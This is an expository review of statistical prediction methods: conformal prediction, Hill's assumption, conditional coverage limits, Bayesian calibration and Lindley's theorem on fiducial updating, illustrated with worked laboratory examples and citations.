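| Coverage | Measurements needed for an upper bound | Measurements needed for a range from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |
| 99% | 99 | 199 |

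The normal model gives a 95 per cent prediction interval from two measurements, though a very wide one. Its only information about values beyond the data is the assumed shape of the curve.

### Scoring a candidate value

Sorting by size works for single numbers, but many predictions concern something else, such as a category or a measurement that depends on room temperature. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed from the late 1990s, ranks observations by how unusual they look. To find a prediction set with error rate α, the statistician does the following.

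1. Choose a score that is larger for observations that fit the rest of the data less well.
2. Add a candidate for the future value to the n past observations.
3. Compute the score of all n + 1 observations, treating them alike.
4. Find the share of the scores that are at least as large as the candidate's, counting its own.
5. Keep the candidate if this share is greater than α, and repeat for every other candidate.

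For the five measurements, a natural score is each number's distance from the average of all six numbers, including the candidate. A candidate of 12 brings the average to 10.42 and lies 1.58 from it, further than any of the real measurements. Only 1/6 of the scores, or 16.7 per cent, are at least as large as the candidate's, so an 80 per cent set leaves it out. A candidate of 11.5 brings the average to 10.33 and lies 1.17 from it, while the measurement 9.1 lies 1.23 away. Two of the six scores are now at least as large as the candidate's, so the set includes it. Repeating this test for every possible candidate gives the interval from 8.45 to 11.6.

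This is a form of the test inversion that Cox described. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain that the share in step 4 is the p-value of a permutation test, which compares the data with every other ordering of them.

The method also works for the coin. After three heads, adding a candidate tail gives three heads and one tail. If the rarer result gets the higher score, only one of the four results, the tail itself, scores that high, a share of 1/4. A 95 per cent set therefore contains both heads and tails, and a 75 per cent set contains only heads. Thatcher's hypergeometric method gives the same sets.

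### Why the coverage is guaranteed

The only candidate that matters for the proof is the value that actually occurs. Adding it to the data gives n + 1 exchangeable observations. The score treats them all alike, so their scores are also exchangeable.

Call an observation extreme if at most α(n + 1) of the scores, counting its own, are as large as its own or larger. The method misses the future value exactly when that value is extreme. Now take the extreme observation with the smallest score. Every extreme observation scores at least as high, so there are at most α(n + 1) of them. By exchangeability, each of the n + 1 observations has the same probability of being extreme, and these probabilities add up to the expected number of extreme observations. Hence

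$$(n+1)\Pr(\text{the future value is extreme}) \le \alpha(n+1),$$

and the method misses with probability at most α.

If no two scores can be equal, the coverage is exactly ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1), where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The true coverage of the laboratory's 80 per cent set is therefore 5/6, or 83.3 per cent. Ties, which are unavoidable with coins, can raise the coverage further. Tian and colleagues note that breaking ties at random makes the method exact, but the prediction then depends partly on a random draw.

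The argument depends on step 2. If the laboratory instead took the average of the five measurements and extended it on each side by the largest distance between a measurement and that average, the interval would be 9.0 to 11.2. This is too short, because residuals tend to be smaller than true forecast errors.

### Full and split conformal prediction

The procedure above is full conformal prediction. Every candidate changes the data, so the statistician must refit the model for each one. This is easy for an average but takes a lot of computation for a large machine-learning model.

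Split conformal prediction, introduced by Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002, needs only one fit. The statistician fits the model to one part of the data and uses the rest, the calibration set, to measure its errors. Suppose the laboratory's fit is the average of its first two measurements, 9.75. The other three measurements lie 0.05, 1.45 and 0.25 from it. The next measurement's distance is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fourth among the four distances, so it is at most 1.45 with probability 3/4. The 75 per cent interval is therefore 9.75 ± 1.45, or 8.30 to 11.20.

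The t interval at that level is shorter, from 8.96 to 11.24. The split interval depends on an arbitrary choice of which measurements to fit. If the laboratory had fitted the average to its last two measurements instead, the interval would have run from 9.1 to 12.1. Both splits give exactly 75 per cent coverage, but neither makes good use of only five measurements.

The split method makes more sense when data are plentiful and the model is complicated. Suppose a laboratory already has a model that predicts a measurement from the room's temperature. It checks the model on nine new measurements and finds these errors (actual value minus prediction):

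−1.3, −0.8, −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9.

For 80 per cent coverage, the laboratory multiplies 0.8 by 10, one more than its nine errors, to get 8. The eighth smallest error, ignoring signs, is 0.9, so if the model predicts 10.0 for the next measurement, the interval is 9.1 to 10.9. For 90 per cent it uses the ninth smallest, 1.3, and the interval is 8.7 to 11.3. For 95 per cent it would need the tenth smallest of nine errors, so the only interval with guaranteed coverage is the whole number line.

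The rule adds one to the number of calibration errors to account for the new observation. With 100 calibration errors and a target of 90 per cent coverage, it takes the 91st smallest, because the 90th would cover the next observation only 90/101 of the time, or 89.1 per cent.

### The choice of score

The proof places no condition on the quality of the model, so the coverage is the same whether the model is good or poor. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, a poor model leads to a large prediction set and an accurate one to a small set. Even a score that consists of random numbers would have the right coverage. At the 95 per cent level, the prediction set would contain every possible value about 95 per cent of the time and be empty otherwise.

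Angelopoulos and colleagues call the score the single most important decision in using the method. They describe several common choices.

- The absolute error gives an interval of the same width for every prediction, as in the example above.
- Dividing that error by an estimate of the local noise makes the width vary. With a cut-off of 2, a noise estimate of 0.4 in a cool room gives a half-width of 0.8, and 1.1 in a warm room gives 2.2.
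- Conformalised quantile regression starts with a model's own estimates of a lower and an upper limit and moves both by the same amount. If the model's limits are 8.5 and 11.0 and the calibration errors show that they are too narrow by 0.3, the interval becomes 8.2 to 11.3. If they are too wide, it shrinks.
- For categories, the score can be minus the probability that the model gives to a label. The prediction set then contains every label whose probability is above a cut-off.

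Researchers have also used a Bayesian model's density as the score, and the coverage guarantee still holds even if the prior is bad. None of these scores guarantees 95 per cent coverage for each kind of case separately, such as warm rooms.

### When the data drift

Exchangeability replaces the parametric model, but this assumption can fail too. Suppose 19 waiting times come from an exponential distribution, and its mean then doubles. The chance that the next wait exceeds the largest of the 19 rises from 5 per cent to about 20 per cent. No calculation on the 19 past times could have revealed the change, because it happened after them.

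The coverage guarantee can fail when the mix of inputs changes, even if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that calibrates its intervals in one environment and then uses them in another where the mix is different. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in cool rooms and 3 in warm ones. If half of a large calibration set comes from each, the 90 per cent interval extends about 3.85 either side of the prediction. In a building with only warm rooms, it contains the outcome just 80 per cent of the time. Datta and colleagues conclude that the intervals are suitable as a final check under the conditions of calibration, but that a pipeline needs a full probability model if it must carry its uncertainty into new conditions.

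If the laboratory knows how the mix has changed, it can weight the calibration errors to match. Counting only the warm-room errors gives a half-width of about 4.93 and restores the 90 per cent coverage. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) develops a weighted version for data that are not exchangeable, in which recent observations can count for more than old ones. The gap between its actual and stated coverage depends on how much the data have drifted. Online versions adjust the level after each observation, depending on whether the interval contained it.

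### Hill's assumption

Ranks also give a predictive distribution. The five measurements divide the number line into six gaps, and before anyone takes a measurement, the sixth is equally likely to land in any of them. In 1968 Bruce Hill proposed keeping these probabilities after seeing the data. This assumption, written A(n) in Hill (1989), *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, gives the next observation an equal chance of falling in each of the n + 1 open intervals formed by n sorted values.

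Under Hill's assumption, the probability that the laboratory's next reading is above 11.2 is 1/6, or 16.7 per cent. The t distribution gives 13.2 per cent. For a reading above 12, Hill's assumption gives only a range, from 0 to 16.7 per cent, because it does not specify how the probability is spread within a gap. The t distribution gives 4.4 per cent, which is within that range, but it assumes that the readings are normally distributed.

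Vovk (2020), in *Conformal predictive distributions*, traces the idea back before Hill to Harold Jeffreys, who argued in 1932 that a third measurement has a one in three chance of falling between the first two. The normal pivot gives exactly the same answer. Fisher rejected the argument but later used similar reasoning about the quantiles of a population, and Arthur Dempster extended that reasoning to future observations in 1963.

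The figure of 1/6, like the t distribution's 13.2 per cent, holds only on average over samples, so using it after seeing the data needs a justification. Hill called Fisher's reason for doing so "logically suspect". He defended the assumption as a description of very vague knowledge about the population, but he also proved that no ordinary prior produces it exactly when ties have probability zero.

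Hill thought A(n) fits best when the data have a "rubbery" scale, where only the order of the values matters. On a scale with fixed units, it can look odd, because it gives the gap from 9.8 to 10.0 the same probability as the gap from 10.4 to 11.2, which is four times as wide. Few people would expect laboratory errors to behave that way.

Statisticians are still extending Hill's assumption. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Posterior Inference via Hill's Prediction Model*, spread the probability evenly within each gap, which gives a full density, and simulate long runs of future observations from it. They have to choose end points for the outer gaps, and the predictions depend on that choice. A reading above 12 would have a probability of 9.3 per cent if the laboratory's scale ended at 13, and 13.2 per cent if it ended at 15. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored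 data* (2026) adapts the assumption to lifetimes known only to lie in some range, as when an engineer finds at an inspection that a part has failed since the last one. It assumes that the timing of inspections is independent of the failures.

### Conformal predictive distributions

Hill's assumption uses only past values of the quantity itself. Conformal predictive distributions, which Vovk, Shen and colleagues study, apply the same idea to a model's errors. The laboratory adds the nine errors above, with their signs, to the new prediction of 10.0, and treats the next measurement as equally likely to fall in each of the ten intervals that the nine resulting values define. The probability of a reading above 10.9 is then 10 per cent, and the probability of one above 10.5 is between 20 and 30 per cent.

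In general, the cumulative probability at a value y is

$$Q(y) = \frac{\text{number of past scores below the score of } y \;+\; \tau}{n+1},$$

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1, and n counts the calibration errors in the split version. (Ties need an extra term.) At the value that actually occurs, Q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the forecasts are calibrated. Setting τ to 0 and to 1 gives lower and upper curves that are 1/(n + 1) apart, or 10 percentage points for nine errors and 0.1 for 999.

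The score must increase with y, or the curve will go down in places and not be a distribution. *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems* (2025) points out that the signed error of an already fitted model always meets this condition. The condition is harder to guarantee in the full version, because each candidate value of y changes the fit. Vovk shows that in least-squares regression the ordinary residual can violate it if an input is far from the others, but a suitably rescaled residual never does.

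Absolute errors cannot give a distribution in this way. They put 80 per cent on the range from 9.1 to 10.9 but don't determine how the other 20 per cent is split between the two sides. *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions* (2026) points out that nested conformal sets in general are compatible with a family of distributions, and gives a way to sample from one of them. Log loss also needs a density, which a step function lacks. *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (2026) addresses this problem.

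Cella and Martin avoid choosing a distribution. They treat the conformal p-value of each candidate value as its plausibility, and the upper probability of an event is the highest plausibility of any value in it. With the distance score on the five measurements, every value above 12 has a p-value of 1/6, so a reading above 12 has an upper probability of 16.7 per cent and a lower probability of zero. Upper and lower probabilities found this way satisfy their validity condition for every event, but a range from zero to 16.7 per cent may be too wide to help someone decide whether to buy an instrument with a longer scale.

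Avoiding a parametric model sacrifices less accuracy as data accumulate. Vovk reports that when the normal regression model is true, the conformal version of least squares approaches the best possible forecast with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. If the model is false, the forecasts remain calibrated as long as the observations are independent draws from one distribution, although they may be too spread out to be useful. The normal model also fits into the conformal framework. If the condition that all orders are equally likely is replaced with the stronger symmetry of the normal model, the conformal predictive distribution becomes Fisher's t distribution.

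## What does 95 per cent coverage say about this particular prediction?

A 95 per cent prediction interval contains the future value in 95 per cent of repetitions, each with a new sample as well as a new future value. But the laboratory already has its five measurements, and it wants to know the chance that the sixth will fall between 7.74 and 12.46. Other samples it might have drawn seem irrelevant. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, object to conformal methods because the guarantees of these methods average over many unobserved data sets. The objection applies to every other method that guarantees coverage.

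The question has more force for predictions than for confidence intervals. Once the laboratory has computed a confidence interval, μ is either inside it or outside, so there is no further frequency to find. The sixth measurement, however, is still random. Measurements like it fall between 7.74 and 12.46 with a definite frequency, which the laboratory could estimate by taking thousands more. That frequency is 99.8 per cent if μ is 10.1 and σ is 0.775. It is 82 per cent if μ is 11 and σ is 1.5, values that the five measurements don't rule out.

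### One past value

The arithmetic is simplest with a single past value from a normal population whose variance is known to be 1. The difference between two draws has variance 2, so the exact 95 per cent interval for the next value is the past value plus or minus 1.96√2, or 2.77. If the past value missed the true mean by d, the chance that this interval contains the next value is

$$\Phi(2.77 - d) - \Phi(-2.77 - d),$$

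where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Past value missed the mean by | Chance that the interval contains the next value | Share of past values that miss by at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 100% |
| 1 | 96.2% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 0.3% |

About 74 per cent of past values lie close enough to the mean to give the interval more than a 95 per cent chance of containing the next observation. The rest give it a lower chance, and the average over all past values is exactly 95 per cent.

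The forecaster cannot tell which row of the table applies. If the past value is 7, the miss is 7 − μ, and μ is unknown. The 95 per cent is the success rate of the rule that produced the interval from 4.23 to 9.77. The chance that this particular interval will contain the next value could be 99 per cent or 78 per cent. A factory that makes thousands of separate forecasts can be content with the rule's success rate, but someone who will make only one has less reason to be. Frequentists have responded by looking for guarantees that average over fewer cases unlike the one in hand.

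### Conditioning on an ancillary statistic

Sometimes the data do show which case holds. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to decide whether to take one measurement or a hundred, with σ known to be 1. The prediction interval "average plus or minus 2.44" has 95 per cent coverage averaged over the toss, but its coverage is 91.6 per cent after one measurement and 98.5 per cent after a hundred. The laboratory knows how many measurements it took, so instead of quoting the average coverage, it should use plus or minus 2.77 after one measurement and 1.97 after a hundred.

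The number of measurements is an ancillary statistic here, meaning that its distribution does not depend on the unknown parameters. On its own it carries no information about μ, but it determines how precisely the laboratory can estimate μ. Conditioning on it means counting only the repetitions with the observed number of measurements.

Other ancillary statistics are less obvious. If measurements are spread evenly over a range of width 1 around an unknown centre, the distance between two of them is ancillary. If they are 0.9 apart, they must lie near opposite ends of the range, so the centre is within 0.05 of their midpoint. If they are 0.1 apart, the centre could be 0.45 away. The interval "midpoint plus or minus 0.665" has 95 per cent coverage overall, but it always contains the next measurement when the first two are 0.9 apart and contains it 91 per cent of the time when they are 0.1 apart.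 Conditioning on the distance gives half-widths of 0.48 and 0.74 respectively, each with 95 per cent coverage among samples with that distance.

Conditioning on ancillary information does not change the coverage of the t interval from the laboratory's five measurements. In the normal model, this information is the pattern of the data, meaning each measurement's distance from the average in units of s. The pattern is independent of both the average and s, so the interval has 95 per cent coverage whatever the pattern is. That coverage is still an average over samples whose mean was close to μ and samples whose mean was far from it.

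### Guarantees that hold for most samples

A forecaster can also ask for an interval whose chance of containing the next observation is high for most samples, instead of high on average across samples. Tolerance intervals based on a normal model do this, and some methods do it without a parametric model. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) calls this property training-conditional coverage and cites work by Vovk in 2012 as an example.

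The calculation depends on a fact about ranks that Snell and Griffiths also use. For n independent draws from any continuous distribution, every way of dividing the population among the n + 1 gaps between and beyond the draws is equally likely, so the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to 1. With 19 past measurements, the share of the population below the largest averages 95 per cent, but it is under 90 per cent in 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5 per cent, of samples. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the population lies below the largest measurement, the laboratory would need 59 measurements.

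The adjustment is smaller with more data. With 100 calibration errors, using the 96th smallest instead of the 91st gives a success rate of at least 90 per cent in more than 95 per cent of samples.

Snell and Griffiths apply the Dirichlet distribution to the sample in hand, so a user can state a probability, given the observed errors, that the true failure rate is below some limit. Averaging over the same distribution gives the usual conformal rule. Their bound holds for every prior over the unknown distribution of errors, but they assume that the shares keep their Dirichlet distribution after the user has seen the errors. Hill needed a similar assumption about the gaps between past values. Without such an assumption, the guarantee covers 95 per cent of samples, but the forecaster cannot tell whether this sample is among them.

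### Coverage for this kind of case

Forecasters often know something about the next case, but ordinary coverage is an average that includes cases unlike it. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. The ranges could have 95 per cent coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right often enough for everyone else.

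If the doctor can name the groups that matter in advance, the remedy is to calibrate separately within each one. In the earlier example, separate cut-offs for warm and cool rooms would give 90 per cent coverage in both. But a distribution-free 95 per cent interval of finite length needs at least 19 calibration errors from its own group, so twenty groups would need at least 380 in total.

Taken to its limit, this approach would give 95 per cent coverage at every exact value of the predictors, for every combination of age, weight and medical history. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, showed that no useful method can guarantee this for all distributions. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, any method that does must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every predictor value whose own probability is zero.

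The proof turns on changes that the data could not reveal. Take room temperature as the predictor, and ask for a forecast at exactly 20.37 degrees. The laboratory has never measured at exactly that temperature. Its data are therefore compatible with a world where readings are ordinary everywhere except in a tiny band around 20.37 degrees, where they all equal one million. In that world the interval at 20.37 degrees must contain one million at least 95 per cent of the time. If the band is narrow enough, the past data will almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the interval must contain one million about 95 per cent of the time in the ordinary world too. The same argument works for any other number y. The expected length of the interval C is then

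$$E[\text{length of } C] = \int \Pr(y \in C)\, dy \;\ge\; \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 0.95 \, dy = \infty .$$

The doctor might make a weaker request, for 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, without saying in advance which groups. A crude solution is to give everybody a 99.5 per cent interval. The overall failure rate is then at most 0.5 per cent, so even if all the failures fell within one tenth of the population, only 5 per cent of the intervals in that tenth would fail. Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous predictors, no distribution-free method can do essentially better. When the errors are normal, the resulting intervals are at least 43 per cent wider than ordinary 95 per cent intervals.

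Barber and colleagues achieve a restricted version by modifying the split conformal method so that it guarantees coverage over a chosen family of groups, such as all the patients within some distance of a given patient. The intervals are close to the best of their kind if the family is simple enough for the amount of data. With 50 patients and 101 or more recorded characteristics, this family is too complex, and the crude bound applies again to any method that must work for all exchangeable data.

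Later work has not removed the obstacle. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves the impossibility again by rewriting coverage at each predictor value as ordinary coverage over a different class of distributions. Zhang and Candès's 2024 method, reviewed in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, gets approximate coverage given both the sample and the predictors, but it assumes that the scores follow a mixture distribution. Other statisticians assume that outcomes change smoothly with the predictors, and their coverage for each case approaches the right level as the sample grows. A doctor who wants 95 per cent coverage for this patient has to assume something about how alike the outcomes of similar patients are.

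### The Bayesian answer and its price

Bayesians calculate the probability of the next value given the data in hand, which is what the forecaster asked for. In the example with a single past value x, if μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the Bayesian predictive distribution is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1.5. It gives the interval x ± 2.77 a probability of 97.6 per cent when x is 0 and 85 per cent when x is 3. The prior adds information missing from the sample, because under this prior an x of 3 is probably above μ. With a flat prior, which favours no value of μ over another, the probability is 95 per cent for every x.

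These figures are only as reliable as the prior. Wasserman's *Frasian Inference* (2011) illustrates this by applying the same prior to two observations of variance 1 from a population with mean 0, and to two from a population with mean 5. The prior moves the centre of the forecast a third of the way from the observed average to 0. This does little harm when the population mean is 0, but when it is 5, the Bayesian 95 per cent interval contains the next value only about 70 per cent of the time.

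Wasserman's remedy is to use full conformal prediction, with the Bayesian predictive density as the score. The method's rank correction guarantees the coverage whatever the prior, so the prior affects only the size of the region. A good prior tends to make it smaller.

Two observations are too few to show this at 95 per cent, although Wasserman's plot uses that level. The published formula for the p-value leaves out the candidate's own score. The guarantee requires that score to be counted, and the p-value is then never below one third, so the 95 per cent region is the whole number line. The formula as printed gives a finite region, but its coverage is only two thirds. The table therefore also compares the methods at two-thirds coverage, for two illustrative pairs of observations. The coverage figures refer to repeated samples from a population with the stated mean.

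| Region for the next value | Mean 0, observations −0.5 and 0.5 | Mean 5, observations 4.5 and 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 95% | −2.26 to 2.26 (coverage 95.9%) | 1.07 to 5.60 (coverage 70.5%) |
| Bayesian, 66.7% | −1.12 to 1.12 (coverage 68.8%) | 2.22 to 4.45 (coverage 30.3%) |
| Rank-corrected, 66.7% | −1.00 to 1.00 (coverage 66.7%) | −1.00 to 5.50 (coverage 66.7%) |

The corrected region is longer because the prior is bad, and most of the extra length is on the side where the prior expected the value to be. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a version with a separate calibration set. Under certain assumptions, this version's prediction sets have the smallest average size of any conformal method with the same coverage, averaged over both data and parameters. But after the correction, the 66.7 per cent is again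 an average over samples, so it is no longer a Bayesian probability for this particular prediction.

The prior has less influence as data accumulate. After twenty observations from the population with mean 5, the uncorrected Bayesian 95 per cent interval has coverage of about 94.4 per cent. Wasserman gives harder cases, such as estimating an entire distribution function, where the usual Bayesian band generally has a worst-case coverage of zero.

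Cella and Martin tested individual probabilities instead of intervals. They drew samples of five from a population spread evenly between −5 and 5, and counted how often a Bayesian predictive distribution gave the range from 3 to 5 a probability at or below a chosen level and the next value landed there. For some levels this happened more often than the level allows, both with a normal model and with a flexible nonparametric one. Cella and Martin acknowledge that nobody claims Bayesian predictions are reliable in this sense, but a gambler who used them to price bets could lose steadily on the low-priced ones.

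### Would the forecaster notice?

Under Wasserman's prior, the average of two observations has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 of being at least 5 away from 0, so an average of 5 should trouble anyone who holds that prior. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) asked how a coherent forecaster can interpret such a warning.

Dawid considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, knowing everything that has happened so far. Suppose we select days by any rule that does not depend on the day's own weather, such as taking all the days with a forecast near 30 per cent. Dawid proved that if the set of selected days grows without limit, a coherent forecaster is certain that the share of rainy days in it will approach the average forecast. If each day scores 1 for rain and 0 for dry, the score minus the forecast has an expected value of zero given the past, by the forecaster's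 own probabilities, so these differences average out to zero. Likewise, a coherent forecaster who issues 75 per cent intervals for the next day's temperature is certain that, in the long run, 75 per cent of them will contain the actual temperature.

Suppose 80 per cent of several thousand temperatures turn out to be above a forecaster's medians. Under the forecaster's own distribution, these were independent events with probability one half, so the forecaster must conclude that the record was bad luck and has no bearing on tomorrow. Raising tomorrow's median to compensate would be incoherent, because the original median already took the whole record into account. Dawid could not accept this, and argued that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as they would a statistical system, modifying or replacing them when they fail. He admitted that doing so is incoherent and does not guarantee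 better forecasts.

Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with the paper, accepted the theorem but saw no paradox in it, because no finite record contradicts a claim about the infinite long run and a coherent forecaster has already decided how to respond to every possible record. He added that nobody could write down all those responses, which seems to concede much of Dawid's practical point. The result also depends on feedback. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), forecasters who do not learn the outcomes expect to be calibrated on an exchangeable set of events only if they regard the events as independent. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid called himself "a very untypical Bayesian" when asked about his interest in testing Bayesian models.

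Dawid had left open the possibility of a coherent distribution that learned from its own record and stayed calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled it out. Whatever the forecaster's distribution, the weather could follow a rule under which a forecast of x is followed by rain with probability

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac12 & \text{if } 0 \le x \le \tfrac12, \\ 1 - x & \text{if } \tfrac12 < x \le 1. \end{cases}$$

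It rains on 80 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast and on 30 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast. No forecast x equals f(x), the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, so every forecast is wrong.

This construction uses only the announced probabilities, so it also defeats forecasters who have no prior. The t interval and conformal prediction avoid it by assuming that observations are independent draws from one distribution, or at least exchangeable, which rules out weather that depends on the forecast. Bayesians can protect themselves with a similar assumption. Dawid points out that if the model includes the true distribution and the prior excludes none of the model's parameter values, the forecasts become calibrated in the long run under mild conditions.

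## Does updating one observation at a time require a prior?

Dawid's weather forecaster issues a new probability every day, after learning how the day before turned out. Bayesians need only one rule for this kind of learning. The posterior computed from the data so far becomes the prior for the next update, as *Active Learning* explains in a TU Delft machine learning course. For the coin with a uniform prior, the first head gives the posterior 2θ and a forecast of 2/3 for the next flip. Multiplying 2θ by θ and rescaling gives 3θ² after the second head, with a forecast of 3/4. The third head gives 4/5, the same forecast as processing all three flips at once, so there is no need to keep a record of each flip after using it.

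### The case against updating without a prior

Under a given model, the posterior contains everything the past data can contribute to later forecasts, so the next analyst can update it without the original data. Frequentist results are harder to reuse this way. A p-value is the probability, if some hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Neither a p-value nor a confidence interval is a probability distribution for the parameter, so neither can serve as the prior for the next update. P-values can be combined, but the result depends on the method. If one laboratory reports a p-value of 0.06 and another reports 0.04 for the same hypothesis, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.017, while converting them to normal scores and adding gives 0.010.

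Testing repeatedly as data arrive causes a second problem. Suppose a laboratory that knows σ tests whether μ is 10 after every new measurement, with the usual 5 per cent cut-off. If μ is 10, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent after ten tests and 32 per cent after fifty, and it approaches certainty if testing continues indefinitely. A posterior doesn't depend on how many times anyone has looked at the data. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, makes this point on his blog, Statistical Thinking, where he told a reader that he doesn't see how a Bayesian could need to keep track of sampling intentions.

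*Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis* (Matloff, 2025) reproduces an exchange on X from March 2025. Harrell and the frequentist Norm Matloff argued mostly about priors and the meaning of repeated trials, but another participant, Arman Oganisian, brought in prediction. A doctor might want the probability that the current patient will relapse within a year. Matloff would have the doctor give the percentage of similar patients who relapse. Oganisian objected that this describes a group, whereas a Bayesian can give the probability for this patient, given the outcomes of the patients the doctor has already seen.

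Matloff's percentage also changes with experience. A doctor who has seen 30 relapses among 100 similar patients says 30 per cent, and after one more relapse says 31/101, or 30.7 per cent. Nobody disputes that frequentists can recalculate like this, but it is harder to say whether they can take a distribution obtained without a prior and update it by Bayes's theorem.

### Lindley's theorem

Fisher's fiducial distribution seems like an ideal starting point, because a statistician could compute it from the first data and use it as the prior for later data. L. J. Savage called the fiducial argument an attempt "to make the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian eggs" (quoted in Dawid's 2020 historical review, *Fiducial inference then and now*).

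In 1958 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proved that this works only for a narrow class of models. Let F(x | θ) be the probability that an observation is at most x, and suppose that it falls as θ rises. Fisher's construction gives θ the density −∂F/∂θ. If this is also the posterior from some prior π(θ), then

$$-\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\pi(\theta)}{m(x)}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x},$$

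because ∂F/∂x is the likelihood and m(x) rescales the result. The solutions of this equation all have the form

$$F(x \mid \theta) = H\big(U(x) - T(\theta)\big),$$

where m is the slope of U and π is the slope of T. So there must be a scale on which the observation equals the parameter plus noise whose distribution never changes. Statisticians call θ a location parameter on that scale, and the prior is uniform there. Lindley also considered samples of any size, in models where a single number contains all the sample's information about θ (a sufficient statistic). For these models the fiducial argument is inconsistent unless the same condition holds.

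Some common models pass the test. The mean of a normal distribution with known σ is already a location parameter. Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2015), in *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling*, give the scale of a gamma distribution as another example, because taking logarithms turns the product of scale and noise into a sum. *Fiducial, confidence and objective Bayesian posterior distributions for a multidimensional parameter* (2016) shows that when location and scale are both unknown, the fiducial distribution equals the posterior from a prior proportional to 1/σ. The laboratory can therefore start from the fiducial distribution for its first two measurements, update it with the other three, and get the same t curve as before.

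A model for waiting times that now bears Lindley's name fails the test. Its density is

$$f(x \mid \theta) = \frac{\theta^2}{1+\theta}\,(1+x)\,e^{-\theta x}, \qquad x > 0.$$

Computing the fiducial density from a first wait x and multiplying it by the likelihood of a second wait y gives a result proportional to

$$\frac{\theta^3}{(1+\theta)^3}\,e^{-\theta(x+y)}\,\big[1 + (1+\theta)(1+x)\big].$$

The total x + y is a sufficient statistic in this model, so x should affect the result only through the total, but x also appears on its own in the last bracket. Suppose the two waits add up to 2. The fiducial distribution computed from the total gives θ > 1 a probability of 65.4 per cent. Updating one wait at a time gives 65.3 per cent if each wait is 1, and 63.8 per cent if the first is close to 0 and the second close to 2.

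The discrepancy is larger for the coin, which Lindley's theorem does not cover because flips are not continuous. Wang, Hannig and Iyer's fiducial recipe gave an 87.5 per cent probability of heads after three heads. Applying the same recipe to the first flip alone gives θ the density −ln(1 − θ), and updating this with the two remaining heads gives a forecast of 75/88, or 85.2 per cent. Applying the recipe to the first two flips and updating with the third gives 86.7 per cent.

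Defenders of fiducial inference have answered this objection in different ways. *Integrated organic inference (IOI)* (2020) argues that nobody expresses prior knowledge with perfect precision, and that the discrepancy should usually be small when both data sets are at least moderately large. *The fiducial-Bayes fusion* (2023) argues that if the fiducial distribution describes very well what the data reveal about a parameter, a mismatch after updating counts against Bayes's theorem. That conclusion is hard to accept for the waiting times, because the updated answer depends on how the total of 2 is split between the two waits, and the split has no bearing on θ.

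Lindley's theorem rules out starting without a prior and then updating by Bayes' rule, except in location-type models. A forecaster can still recompute a fiducial distribution, or any other prior-free forecast, from all the data after each observation.

### When updating spoils a Bayesian answer

Many Bayesians who have no prior information use an "objective" prior, which is calculated from the model by a formula, often so that the resulting intervals have roughly the right coverage. Welch and Peers (1963), in *On Formulae for Confidence Points Based on Integrals of Weighted Likelihoods*, studied when Bayesian and confidence limits coincide exactly and when they coincide only in large samples. Objective priors depend on the experiment, which causes trouble when a second experiment is of a different kind.

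Suppose a laboratory wants to know the side ℓ of a cube, which is really 5 cm. It first measures the volume, using the objective prior for that measurement, which is uniform over volumes and therefore proportional to ℓ². The measurement is so crude that the posterior is still nearly proportional to ℓ². The laboratory then measures the side directly, with a standard error of 1 cm, and updates. The lower 95 per cent limit for the side now lies above the true value 9.8 per cent of the time, and the upper limit lies below it 1.6 per cent of the time. Each should fail 5 per cent of the time, and would have if the laboratory had ignored the first measurement and used a uniform prior for the side.

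Nic Lewis, who works on estimates of climate sensitivity, described this effect in a 2017 post on Gelman's blog, *Combining independent evidence using a Bayesian approach but without standard Bayesian updating?* He combined several estimates of one quantity, each a ratio of two variables measured with normal errors. He found that a single prior computed for all the evidence together gave almost exact coverage, while standard updating gave far poorer coverage. He computed this prior by squaring the separate Jeffreys' priors, adding them and taking the square root. This works because Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the information an experiment provides, and information adds up across independent experiments.

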